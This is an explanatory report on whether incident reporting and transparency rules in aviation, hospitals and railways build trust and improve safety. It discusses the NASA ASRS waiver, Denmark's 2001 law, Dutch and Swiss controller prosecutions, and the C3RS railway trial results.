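# Do transparency and incident reporting build trust and accountability? Evidence from aviation, medicine, finance and other regulated sectors, and how far it applies to AI

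## What are these regimes meant to do, and what would count as evidence that they work?

An incident is an event in which a system or a person causes harm or comes close to causing it. Incident reporting means telling someone else about such events so that people can learn from them. An event that could have caused harm but didn't is called a near miss, or a close call on the railways. Transparency rules go further by requiring organisations to disclose their failures, performance or conflicts of interest to outsiders. Airlines, railways, nuclear plants, hospitals and banks have had both kinds of rules for decades. People who want similar rules for artificial intelligence often cite that history as proof that openness makes an industry safer, more accountable and more trusted.

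That bundles together several claims about several kinds of rule, and evidence for one claim may do nothing for another.

### Who tells whom

Under confidential reporting, staff report to a body that knows who they are but removes their identity before passing the report on. Britain's railways use such a scheme, the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System (CIRAS). The handbook chapter *Motivations for Incident Reporting* describes how it handled a report from a train driver. The driver sent in a paper form, and one of a small number of investigators interviewed the driver in person or by telephone, never ringing the workplace. The investigator returned the form without keeping a copy, then typed up a record and removed everything that could identify the driver. Managers received anonymised reports of problems every three months, and passengers had no part in the process. NASA's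 aviation reporting system in the United States works on the same principle. An anonymous scheme, in which nobody knows the reporter's name, protects staff identities even better, but investigators can't contact the reporter when an account is unclear.

Mandatory reporting is a legal duty to tell a regulator about defined events, whether or not the public hears of them. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), pilots, maintenance engineers, air traffic controllers and ground handlers have 72 hours to report any occurrence that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to pass the details to the national authority or the EU's aviation safety agency. Regulators and accident investigators across the EU can consult the pooled reports, without personal details, and the public gets aggregate trends.

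Public disclosure means publishing a named organisation's incidents, performance, violations or conflicts of interest. For example, NHS England's *Patient safety data* lists a discontinued statistical series, covering October 2008 to March 2022, that gave the number of patient safety incidents NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals) had reported to a national system. A patient or journalist could see how many incidents the local trust had reported, but not which nurse or doctor had reported them.

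These regimes overlap. The EU regulation requires companies to run a voluntary reporting channel as well as a mandatory one, and it protects people who use either. Published hospital counts depend on staff filing reports, but publishing the counts gives managers a reason to keep them low.

### What "working" could mean

Advocates hope these regimes will improve four different things: reporter trust, public trust, accountability and safety. Reporter trust is staff's belief that a report will lead to action and that nobody will use it against them. Public trust is the willingness of patients, customers or citizens to rely on an organisation or a profession. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Safety means that fewer people come to harm.

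Officials tend not to separate these aims. The EU's lawmakers open their regulation by linking fewer accidents to "ensuring public confidence in aviation transport". In *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, the inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services says external reporting is meant both to hold hospitals accountable and to encourage learning.

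Yet one of these outcomes can improve while another stays the same or gets worse. If a regulator promises staff immunity, they may report more but be held accountable for less. A railway can improve safety by fixing a badly placed signal after a confidential report, without any effect on public trust because passengers never hear about it. A good advertising campaign can raise trust even if the signal is never fixed.

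More trust is also not always better. A patient who relies on a surgeon with a terrible record is worse off for it. Publishing a hospital's death rate is useful if it drives patients away from a dangerous hospital, even though trust falls, but harmful if it drives them away from a safe one. Some scholars argue that transparency can cause this kind of undeserved loss of trust. A survey showing that trust rose or fell is therefore weak evidence by itself of whether a regime works. We also need to know whether the people who lost trust had good reason to, and whether trust is high in reliable organisations and low in unreliable ones. The same applies to trust among staff. An engineer who wrongly believes that managers will act on a warning may stop looking for other ways to raise the alarm.

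### Just culture and safety culture

Reporting schemes ask people to report their own mistakes. Most try to make this easier through a just culture, a workplace rule that honest mistakes go unpunished but recklessness and deliberate violations are punished. Under European Union law, front-line staff should not be punished for acts or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated". In *Just Culture*, Britain's aviation regulator, the UK CAA, considers education or retraining enough for most errors and reserves further regulatory action for serious cases.

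A just culture gives staff less protection than an amnesty. Under the EU rules, people who deliberately fail to report an event they had a duty to report lose protection, even if a colleague's report mentions them. National criminal law still applies, and an injured passenger can still sue. Staff remain accountable, but more for hiding a mistake than for making one. It is hard to distinguish a slip from gross negligence, and much depends on who decides. When the European Commission reviewed the regulation five years after it took effect, the just-culture provisions were a notable difficulty.

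Safety culture is the wider idea, covering an organisation's shared beliefs and habits about safety. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) treats it as the priority an organisation gives to safety, as seen in its assumptions, values and practices. The psychologist James Reason, whose 1997 account shaped how American aviation officials think about safety culture, divided it into parts: staff report problems (a reporting culture), managers treat them fairly when they do (a just culture), and the organisation learns from the reports and is flexible enough to change. The UK CAA's *Industry safety culture* warns that such a culture is vulnerable if staff expect to suffer for reporting problems, or expect nothing to happen when they do.

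Researchers usually measure this kind of culture with staff questionnaires. The National Academies committee advising the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, saw limited value in the scores because a survey captures only the surface of a culture at one moment. It considered surveys mainly useful for starting a conversation. In the autumn of 2023, the FAA surveyed its Office of Aviation Safety, which certifies aircraft, pilots and airlines. About 37% of staff answered, and officials concluded that employees felt free to speak up without fear of retribution. Accident investigators heard a different account at the Air Traffic Organization, the separate FAA branch that runs the control towers.

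### From an event to a change

For any of these regimes to improve safety, someone has to notice an event and report it. Someone then has to analyse the report, preferably alongside similar ones, and a person with authority has to act on the analysis. Finally, the people concerned have to find out what changed and adjust their behaviour or their trust. Staff who see a result are more likely to report again, which is why the EU regulation provides for feedback to reporters. If any of these steps fails, a scheme can receive many reports and still have no effect.

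On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided beside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American transport accidents, found a failure at nearly every step, according to its chair's testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

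The first problem was that helicopter operators around Washington were largely unaware that they had been setting off alarms from jets' collision-avoidance equipment. This equipment can direct a jet's pilots to climb because of a nearby helicopter, but the helicopter's crew may never know if they lack the same equipment.

Reporting was also sparse. Through one voluntary programme, pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024, or about 18 a year. Automated tracking over an overlapping period found 390 encounters a month in which the two came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because pilots also used other reporting systems and many of the 390 encounters would not have seemed worth reporting. By a stricter measure, helicopters on two charted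 routes came within 500 feet of an arriving or departing airplane 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year, which is still well above 18. On the army's side, the brigade safety manager told investigators that nobody had filed any near-midair-collision reports.

FAA analysts made little use of the information that did reach them. The agency's software flagged 874 events around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, because they were mostly checking for broken rules rather than danger.

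Some people did recognize the danger. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a working group of tower controllers proposed moving or closing the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport. Senior managers did not adopt the idea, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation. The FAA also refused to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, saying that "hotspots" are for movements on the airport surface. In the one encouraging case, a helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning of its part in the cockpit alarms, but nobody had a routine way of telling the other operators.

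Trust in reporting varied among staff in this case. Tower controllers had filed 520 reports about the airport through their own programme between 2011 and 2023, and they told investigators that they felt comfortable doing so. Other staff feared retaliation, and some would talk only because they had retired or were about to. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*, an investigator told the board that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". The controllers' willingness to report did not prevent the crash because the process failed after they filed their reports.

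A single disaster can make any organisation look hopeless in hindsight, so a broader sample is useful. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general's office took harm events it had already identified among Medicare patients (mostly Americans over 65) who left hospital in October 2018, and asked the hospitals what they had done about each one. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the figures. Of 266 harm events, 49% never entered a hospital's reporting or surveillance systems, and for another 16% the office could not tell. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not thought of the event as harm. The hospitals had captured 94 events. Of the 48 captured events with enough information to follow further, hospitals investigated 17 and made an improvement after 11. If those 48 are typical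 of captured events, roughly one harm event in ten led to any change.

Not all of that is neglect. Hospitals often skipped an investigation because they judged the event unpreventable or a known complication of treatment, and they were probably right in some cases. Their failure to report events to regulators is harder to excuse. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, but they reported only five, and regulators cannot hold a hospital accountable for an event they don't know about.

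### Why more reports can mean fewer errors

Anyone judging a reporting scheme will be tempted to count the reports. The trouble is that the count is a product of two numbers:

reports = events × share of events that people report

Suppose staff at a hypothetical hospital make 1,000 medication errors in a year and report 5% of them, which gives 50 reports. The hospital then brings in a just-culture policy and better training. The next year staff make 700 errors and report 20%, which gives 140 reports. Errors have fallen by 30%, but a newspaper that saw only the reports would conclude that the hospital had become almost three times as dangerous. If a new manager instead punished people for speaking up, reports could fall while errors rose, and the hospital would appear safer.

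In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) set out to show that better-led hospital units make fewer drug errors, but across eight units, detected error rates were higher where staff thought well of their nurse manager and their unit. Edmondson interpreted this to mean that detected errors depend on both actual errors and people's willingness to report them, and that willingness may matter more where mistakes have serious consequences. Eight units is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the number of detected errors cannot be used as a measure of safety.

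Bodies that run reporting systems acknowledge that report counts don't reliably measure safety. NHS England's *Quarter 3 2025/26 (October, November, December 2025)* warns that a low recording rate may reflect under-recording rather than a safe hospital, and attributes the yearly rise in recorded events to a likely improvement in recording culture. The FAA says users should not generally use the NASA-run database to establish trends, though it may be very good for spotting hazards. The European Commission counts a growing number of reports among the achievements of the EU regulation, which is fair as a judgement on reporting but doesn't show how many aircraft came close to crashing.

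Comparisons between groups have the same problem. US rail data for 1997 to 2000, which *Motivations for Incident Reporting* reproduces, include 119 deaths and 33,738 injuries among railway employees on duty, against 31 deaths and 1,466 injuries among contractors. Employees had about six times as many recorded injuries per death. Contractors may do more lethal jobs, or they may not report some injuries because they want further contracts, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

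The solution is to count events in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report them. Radar tracks made this possible at Washington, and the inspector general's earlier review did it for hospital patients. Surveys can also help if respondents are sampled properly. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that researchers who choose whom to ask by a known probability mechanism can draw statistical conclusions about the whole population. Voluntary reports don't allow this, because they come only from people who chose to submit them.

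Even an accurate count of near misses may be a poor guide to the risk of disaster, because the two may have different causes. Wright analysed 165 CIRAS reports and found that technical faults made up about 21% of the causes of near misses but 1% of the causes of unsafe acts, such as a driver ignoring a procedure. The main causes of unsafe acts were management and organisational problems. A railway could therefore reduce near misses by cleaning the rails without changing the conditions that lead to another kind of accident.

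### What different studies can show

Research on these regimes varies greatly in strength. The weakest design for establishing cause and effect is the survey correlation, which checks whether people's answers to two questions go together. A National Academies review of incident reporting at airports cites one such study, by Probst and Estrada (2010). Among employees who saw a poor safety climate or lax enforcement of safety rules, more than three accidents went unreported for each one reported. But a worker whose boss ignored their injury may rate the climate badly for that very reason, so the study cannot establish that a better climate would produce more reports.

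A before-and-after comparison can show that outcomes changed after a new rule or practice, but not that the rule or practice caused the change. The same review describes a hospital that renamed its "incident reports" as "condition reports" to remove the stigma. A year later, staff were reporting more minor matters and the number of severe events had dropped. The new name may have helped, but so may new equipment, a quieter year, or staff grading events as less severe. National rules are even harder to judge this way because governments often pass them after a disaster, when the accident rate is unusually high and likely to fall anyway. TechTarget notes that the inspector general found US hospitals missing 86% of harm events in 2012, against 49% in the later study. Hospitals do seem to be catching more, but two points in time can't show which law, software or habit caused the improvement.

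Adding a control group solves part of this problem. Suppose serious errors fall from 10 to 6 per thousand patients in hospitals with a new rule, and from 10 to 8 in hospitals without it. The estimated effect of the rule is then a fall of 2 per thousand, not 4. This estimate is right only if error rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which is doubtful if the hospitals that adopted it were already keener to reduce errors.

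In a natural experiment, something outside the organisations' control determines which of them a rule covers, such as a size threshold or a law that takes effect in some regions a year before others. Firms just above and just below a threshold are probably much alike, so a difference in their later conduct is good evidence that the rule caused it. The result may hold only for firms near that threshold.

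A randomised trial is the strongest design for testing whether a rule works. Researchers choose at random who is subject to the rule, and with enough participants, differences in enthusiasm, luck and prior record even out between the groups. Trials suit small interventions, such as a new form or a different way of showing patients a hospital's record. Governments rarely assign a national reporting law at random, and a six-month trial cannot show whether a culture changed over ten years.

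The choice of outcome matters as much as the study's design. Even a flawless trial can show only a change in reporting if reports are all it counts. Counting accidents would be better, but the safest industries have too few of them. If an airline industry averages two fatal crashes a year, it will have a year with none about one time in seven by chance alone, so a crash-free year after a new rule is weak evidence that the rule worked. Researchers therefore often measure staff attitudes, reporting rates or rule violations instead, and have to argue separately that changes in these lead to fewer deaths.

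## What makes people willing to report their own mistakes?

When pilots or air traffic controllers report their own mistakes, the reports may be used as evidence to punish them. Regulators have tried to remove that risk by keeping reports secret, promising not to punish, or both. Abrupt changes in the rules or the risk of prosecution in a few countries give some idea of how much these protections matter.

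### How NASA's system protects the people who use it

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, because its crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the anniversary newsletter of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.

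When the FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, most aviation organisations opposed it because they didn't trust the agency (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). The FAA had run a scheme for reporting near misses between 1968 and 1971, but it withdrew the promise of immunity after about a year, and reports fell so far that it abandoned the scheme. Because of this distrust, the FAA arranged in August 1975 for the reports to go instead to NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish pilots. NASA's system opened in April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold. The FAA had already offered to waive discipline under its own programme, so much of the rise probably came from the change of recipient, and from pilots' and controllers' organisations agreeing to recommend the new system to their members.

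Anyone in aviation can send NASA a report, by post or online. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles these reports. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, so that an analyst can call with questions. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Staff then delete everything in the report that could identify the reporter or anyone else involved. If a hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA, again without names.

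The FAA promises not to ask for these reports or use them to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, for example from a controller who saw it, it can record the violation but will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence. This waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the reporter wrote to NASA within 10 days, and the FAA has not found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years. It does not cover mistakes that reveal a lack of competence. Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA forwards them, with names attached, to the FAA and to accident investigators or the Justice Department.

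NASA received about 400 reports a month in the programme's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. Some of that growth may come from heavier air traffic, or from airlines forwarding copies of reports made to their own staff programmes.

### A model of the decision

A simple model shows what each protection does. Let L be the penalty for the mistake, p the chance of suffering it after reporting, and q the chance of suffering it after staying silent, since someone else may find out. Let b be the value the person places on reporting, such as the satisfaction of getting a hazard fixed, minus the trouble of filling in the form. The person reports if

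b + qL > pL

In other words, the value of reporting must exceed the extra risk it brings, (p − q)L.

Suppose a controller lets two aircraft get too close and nobody else seems to notice. A penalty would cost the controller 200 days' pay, counting legal fees and lost work. The chance of a penalty is 2% after silence, and reporting is worth 2 days' pay. The left side is then 2 + 0.02 × 200 = 6. The right side depends on the rules:

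| Rules | p | b + qL | pL | Reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10% | 6 | 20 | No |
| Confidentiality only | 2% | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| Confidentiality and a waiver | 1% | 6 | 2 | Yes |

Confidentiality lowers the risk of punishment for someone who reports a mistake (p) to the risk for someone who stays silent (q), so reporting adds no risk. A waiver of punishment can lower p below q, because it also protects the reporter if someone else reveals the mistake. A controller who sees no other value in reporting (b = 0) then still has a reason to file a report.

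Compulsory reporting is less effective than it sounds. A fine for staying silent matters only if someone finds out. The chance of that is 2% here, so without any protection, the fine would have to exceed 700 days' pay to change this controller's decision.

People act on what they believe p and q to be, and a regulator with a bad reputation may be unable to convince them that p is low. b matters too. The consultant Antonio Cortés told Pierobon (*Trusting the Process*, 2026) that the belief that a report will lead to action often outweighs everything else. John Goglia, a former member of the NTSB, considers confidentiality less important than organisations assume, because colleagues can usually guess who wrote a report. These are practitioners' impressions, but they fit the model. If nobody reads the reports, b can fall below zero, and confidentiality alone will no longer be enough to make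 people report.

### Denmark opens its files, then closes them

Denmark comes close to a natural experiment on how disclosure affects reporting. In 1997, the country's freedom-of-information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. Airlines complained, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by a director at the regulator.

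Danish controllers also feared punishment, so they kept quiet when aircraft came too close together. In 2000 the chairman of their association described the problem on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee took it up. Parliament then voted unanimously for a new law. It took effect in August 2001, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization. The regulator's own account also dates the law to 2001, although the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) dates the proposal to 2002.

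Under the Danish law described in SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), pilots, controllers and mechanics can be fined for failing to report an incident. If they report within 72 hours, they are immune from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law also removed the public's right to read the reports and made it an offence for officials to leak them.

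Reports of operational problems in flight rose by more than 75%. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and by late March 2007 it had received 20,722 since the law took effect, or about 3,700 a year.

In the law's first year, air traffic controllers' reports of aircraft coming too close together, which they had also filed before the law, roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Total reports rose from 15 to 980, but this exaggerates the law's effect on controllers' willingness to report, because the law also required them to report many lesser events, such as equipment failures and departures from procedure.

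The fall after 1997 is the better evidence on confidentiality, because the files were opened by a court-enforceable right of access rather than by a change in safety or in the penalties for mistakes. But it compares only two years in one country, with no control group. The 2001 law changed the duty to report, confidentiality and the penalties together. Denmark's air traffic control company also briefed every controller, set up a new investigation department and began telling people who filed reports what it had found. Nobody can say how much each change contributed.

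### Prosecutions in the Netherlands and Switzerland

On December 10, 1998, a Delta Air Lines jet was taking off from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in poor visibility when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. They stopped in time. Investigators blamed the set-up of the control tower as well as the controllers' misunderstanding of where the 747 was. The buttons for the runway's stop lights had confusing labels, for instance, and the assistant controller had no ground-radar screen. A prosecutor nevertheless charged the assistant, a trainee controller and the trainee's supervisor.

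Accounts of the verdict differ because two courts ruled on the case. According to SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022), a court acquitted the assistant in August 2001 and fined the other two about $450 each. In September 2002 an appeal court found all three guilty of an infringement but imposed no penalty. Moxon, in the magazine Flight International, describes this second ruling as finding the controllers "not to be devoid of blame".

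Incident reports from Dutch air traffic controllers fell by half. SKYbrary places the drop during the years of legal proceedings, while LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic control company, says reports "tumbled" after the 2002 convictions. These accounts don't give yearly figures, so it is hard to tell when the fall began or whether something else contributed. LVNL calls this one of the only reported cases in which a prosecution harmed reporting at an air traffic control organisation. The popular claim that prosecutions discourage staff from reporting therefore relies heavily on one episode, and much of the evidence about it comes from the employer of the people prosecuted.

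Interviews offer some support. For a master's thesis, *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*, Houtman (2009), a former aviation police officer who had moved to Dutch air traffic control, drew on 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires and found less willingness to report in some fields. Houtman also found that some people estimate the risk of prosecution poorly. A young pilot said she would answer police questions honestly after a hypothetical collision, and was appalled to learn that her answers could lead to her arrest. Learning about a real prosecution may sharply raise people's estimate of that risk, even if the true risk has hardly changed.

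The Netherlands has since restricted prosecution. Under a 2007 arrangement, the state generally does not prosecute unintentional violations it learns about through mandatory reports, unless they involve gross negligence. LVNL says there have been no prosecutions in commercial aviation for more than ten years and describes its reporting culture as excellent.

Swiss law lets prosecutors charge someone who negligently endangers air traffic, even if nobody is hurt. *Just Culture in Switzerland* (Hummel and Baumgartner, 2023) describes three cases against civilian controllers. One was against Hummel, who was on duty when two jets began taking off on crossing runways at Zurich in 2011. Hummel was acquitted at trial but convicted on appeal, and the country's highest court overturned the conviction in 2019, more than eight years after the incident. A Zurich court acquitted another controller in 2021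 over a near collision in 2012.

Only the third case ended in a final conviction. In April 2013 a Ryanair pilot asked to climb but gave no call sign, and the controller cleared a different Ryanair aircraft. The first aircraft climbed anyway and came within 1.5 kilometres horizontally and 198 metres vertically of another jet. VISCHER's *Conviction of air traffic controller* (2019), a law firm's commentary, reports that the highest court upheld a suspended penalty of 18,000 Swiss francs in June 2019. Swissinfo reports that in a later military case, an appeal court found an air force controller guilty over a fighter jet's collision with a mountain. Because that was an accident, the American and Danish protections would not have covered it either.

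The air traffic control company Skyguide feared that reporting would decline, according to m-q.ch's *Skyguide comments on safety culture*. But the national number of incident reports has been rising since 2019 and was 12,751 in 2024, according to the *Annual Safety Report 2024* (2025) from FOCA, the Swiss aviation regulator. FOCA attributes the rise to a better reporting culture, the recovery of air traffic after the pandemic and more jamming of GPS signals.

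These figures cover all of aviation, so they could hide a fall among controllers. If controllers filed a tenth of all reports and then halved their reporting, the total would drop by only 5%, and the roughly 20% rise in 2024 alone would more than offset that. The risk to Swiss staff may also have stayed low. Keusch (2022), an official at the regulator, wrote that at most 0.5% of reports led to the regulator's own administrative or penal proceedings. With the illustrative penalty of 200 days' pay, the expected loss per report is at most one day's pay, not counting criminal prosecutions. The Swiss figures are too coarse to refute the Dutch story, but they suggest that a conviction need not cause reporting to collapse across an industry.

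### Do more reports mean fewer accidents?

The Danish and Dutch cases suggest that people report more when they have protection and less when they lose it, but these cases don't show that protection prevents accidents. NASA acknowledges in its newsletter that no one can know how many accidents its reporting system has prevented.

There is better evidence that reports lead to fixes. Eisenbraun describes a pilot flying near Las Vegas on a moonless night. Controllers had cleared the pilot to descend to 3,500 feet, and the pilot had to ask at least three times before learning that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report. It alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures. The change plausibly saved someone's life, but nobody can verify that.

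Denmark's aviation regulator noticed many reports of aircraft straying onto runways and ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Reported cases involving private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. The early rise may mean that the campaign made pilots more willing to report. The later fall may be a real improvement, particularly since the problem was largely confined to one airport with a complicated layout. But these figures are counts of reports, so the fall could also mean that private pilots lost interest in filing them.

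### Does immunity shield wrongdoers?

Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, thought so in 1979. In 1976 and 1977, the two full years for which he gave figures, the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but could not pursue another 116 because of the NASA waiver. At the time, one report protected everyone involved in an incident, including people who had reported nothing. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. The model predicts that people will behave this way if a report works like insurance.

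Bond proposed to keep the reports confidential but end the waiver. In the model, p would then equal q, and anyone who saw value in reporting would still report. Pilots disagreed, and the president of their union warned that people would stop providing details if the FAA could build a case against them, even though the FAA would not have seen their reports. The critics' best argument was that pilots distrusted the FAA too much to believe its assurances.

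Critics also disputed how much the waiver had damaged enforcement. John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee overseeing the FAA, found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the agency did not check with NASA within the 45 days allowed. Other defenders of the waiver pointed out that none of the abuses had involved an accident or injury, but this argument was weak because the waiver had never covered accidents.

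The two sides compromised. The waiver now protects only people who can prove they filed a report themselves, and the FAA can complete its investigation and record a violation. Narrowing the immunity evidently did not destroy the system, since NASA was receiving about 5,500 reports a year at the time of the compromise and received 106,087 in 2023.

Just culture offers a similar answer. In a foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's guide, James Reason argues that a promise never to blame anyone fails to deal with people who knowingly and repeatedly take dangerous risks. He estimates that organisations judge only about 10% of the actions contributing to bad events to be culpable, a rough figure from a few aviation organisations. If that is right, a regulator can protect most reporters and still punish the reckless. Denmark's air traffic investigators can also give managers the name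 of a controller who no longer seems competent, and the employer can then retrain them or take them off duty.

This answers the objection that immunity protects dangerous people, but some careless people will still escape a penalty. That loss of accountability is worth accepting only if their reports make flying safer.

### What the public gives up

A regulator can't promise air traffic controllers that outsiders will never read their reports and also give journalists the right to read them. Denmark tried giving the public access, but the number of reports fell by half, and it made them confidential. The public now gets anonymised statistics and, since 2004, an account of what the regulator did in response to the reports.

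Removing individuals' names may not be enough to gain the support of staff and companies. Before aviation organisations would support NASA's system, they got the FAA to agree to remove all references to individual airlines and to makes and models of aircraft from the database. A passenger could therefore learn that crews were misreading a certain kind of clearance, but not which airline they worked for.

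Publishing only the findings of official investigations does not fully avoid the problem, because prosecutors can use them. Switzerland makes its investigators' reports public, and the prosecutor used one to charge Hummel. Under the Dutch arrangement, a prosecutor needs a judge's permission to get data from a company's internal safety investigation after a mandatory report. This preserves some accountability, since a judge can grant access in a serious case, but the public still cannot see the data.

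## What happened when railways and nuclear plants shared their failures in confidence?

Airliners crash too rarely for researchers to tell quickly whether confidential reporting prevents accidents. Trains derail far more often, usually in a yard and with little damage, so researchers can compare the number of derailments before and after a reporting scheme begins. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison at four American railroads. American nuclear plants offer a different kind of evidence. Their owners have reviewed one another's safety since the early 1980s without telling the public the results.

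### How the railway scheme works

In 2002, officials at the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety in the United States, noticed that accidents caused by human error had not fallen much in a decade. Workers had good reason not to report their mistakes. Managers punished rule-breaking, and a 1908 law compensates injured railroad workers only if they prove that their employer was negligent, which gives each side a financial reason to blame the other.

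The FRA responded with the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system. Between 2007 and 2011, two freight railroads (Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific) and two passenger railroads (New Jersey Transit and Amtrak) each began a five-year trial.

A worker who has a close call reports it to an outside agency, at first the Bureau of Transportation Statistics and now NASA. As in aviation, the agency removes identifying details, but it then sends the account to a peer review team of union members, managers and FRA inspectors. The team works out the causes and recommends changes, and senior managers decide whether to make them. Many of the changes were modest. One railroad moved a dumpster because a truck had been getting too close to the track. Another installed a camera where a foreman had thrown a switch without seeing that a train was still there.

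In return, workers escape punishment for violations that the railroad, the unions and the FRA have agreed to cover. The FRA also waives rules that would require a railroad to revoke a locomotive engineer's certification. Workers must also tell a manager about some events, such as running a train through a switch set the wrong way, because this damages the switch and someone has to repair it before the next train arrives. At the three sites with figures, 56% of 1,630 reports concerned events that the railroad would not otherwise have known about.

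### What changed at each site

The evaluators compared three to four years of records from before the scheme with several years from after it started. They numbered the sites to disguise them.

| Site | Outcome | Before | After | Change | Change in comparison area | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-error derailments per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% | +9% (not significant) | Yes |
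| 2 | Derailments from damaged switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% | No data | Yes |
| 2 | Injuries per month | 9.29 | 7.60 | −18% | No data | Yes |
| 3 | Yard derailments per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20% | No data | No |
| 3 | Discipline hearings per month | 3.3 | 2.0 | −39% | No data | Yes |
| 4 | All derailments per year | 22 | 15 | −32% | −40% | Yes |
| 4 | Human-error derailments per year | 3.8 | 2.2 | −41% | −39% | No |

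For Site 2, the "before" period also includes months after the launch when staff made little use of the scheme. The evaluators credited the scheme with fewer derailments at Sites 1, 2 and 3, although the fall at Site 3 narrowly missed their threshold for significance. The monthly cost of human-error accidents at Site 1 fell by 53%, but the change was not significant, even after they excluded one month with a derailment that cost over $2 million. Injury rates did not improve at Sites 3 and 4, and Site 1 supplied no injury figures.

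Site 3 avoided an estimated 89 discipline hearings, saving about $890,000, and staff at Site 1 reported a 90% drop in hearings. These reductions are weak evidence of better safety. The scheme rules out many of the punishments that hearings decide, so there would be fewer hearings even if everyone worked exactly as before. Derailments did not rise, which is more informative because an obvious objection to immunity is that it makes workers careless.

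Workers at all four sites came to rate their supervisors more highly on qualities such as fairness. Site 3 ran its own survey and did not share individual answers, so nobody could test whether its improvement was statistically significant. The other surveys relied on volunteers, who may have differed from colleagues who didn't answer. Relations with supervisors improved even at Site 4, where the scheme had no detectable effect on derailments, so safety culture scores are a poor substitute for accident counts.

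Site 4 was the least successful site, yet it had by far the most reports, about 3.1 a month for every 100 eligible workers, more than three times the rate at any other site. Many of the reports lacked the detail needed to find a cause, and some workers treated the scheme as a "get out of jail free" card. Managers punished some people who had filed reports, and one of them lost six months' work. The share of surveyed workers who said they would report an incident fell from 82% to 62% at Site 4, while at Sites 1 and 2 it rose from about half to 83%. Yet the number of reports at Site 4 hardly changed, as one would expect if workers were filing them mainly to protect themselves.

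### Did the scheme cause the improvement?

Human-error derailments fell by 41% at Site 4, as they did at Site 1. But they also fell by 39% in parts of Site 4's railroad without the scheme, so something else was probably responsible. Without that comparison, Site 4 would have looked like a success. Sites 2 and 3 had no comparison figures, and their derailments fell by less than Site 4's.

Site 1 has the strongest statistical evidence, because derailments fell there but not at a similar location on the same railroad. Its derailment rate started at more than twice the comparison location's, so it had more room to improve. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the drop, since the "before" figures cover three and a half years.

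A more serious problem is that Site 1 had another safety programme running during part of the trial. Ranney and colleagues argue that the comparison still shows an effect of close-call reporting, but they had rejected another possible comparison location because it had a competing safety programme. Site 1 had two programmes and the chosen location apparently had neither, so the comparison cannot separate the two programmes' effects. Such programmes can have large effects. When the Federal Railroad Administration (2012) evaluated a different safety programme at Union Pacific's San Antonio unit, derailments and other incidents fell by 81%, with no fall at comparison locations.

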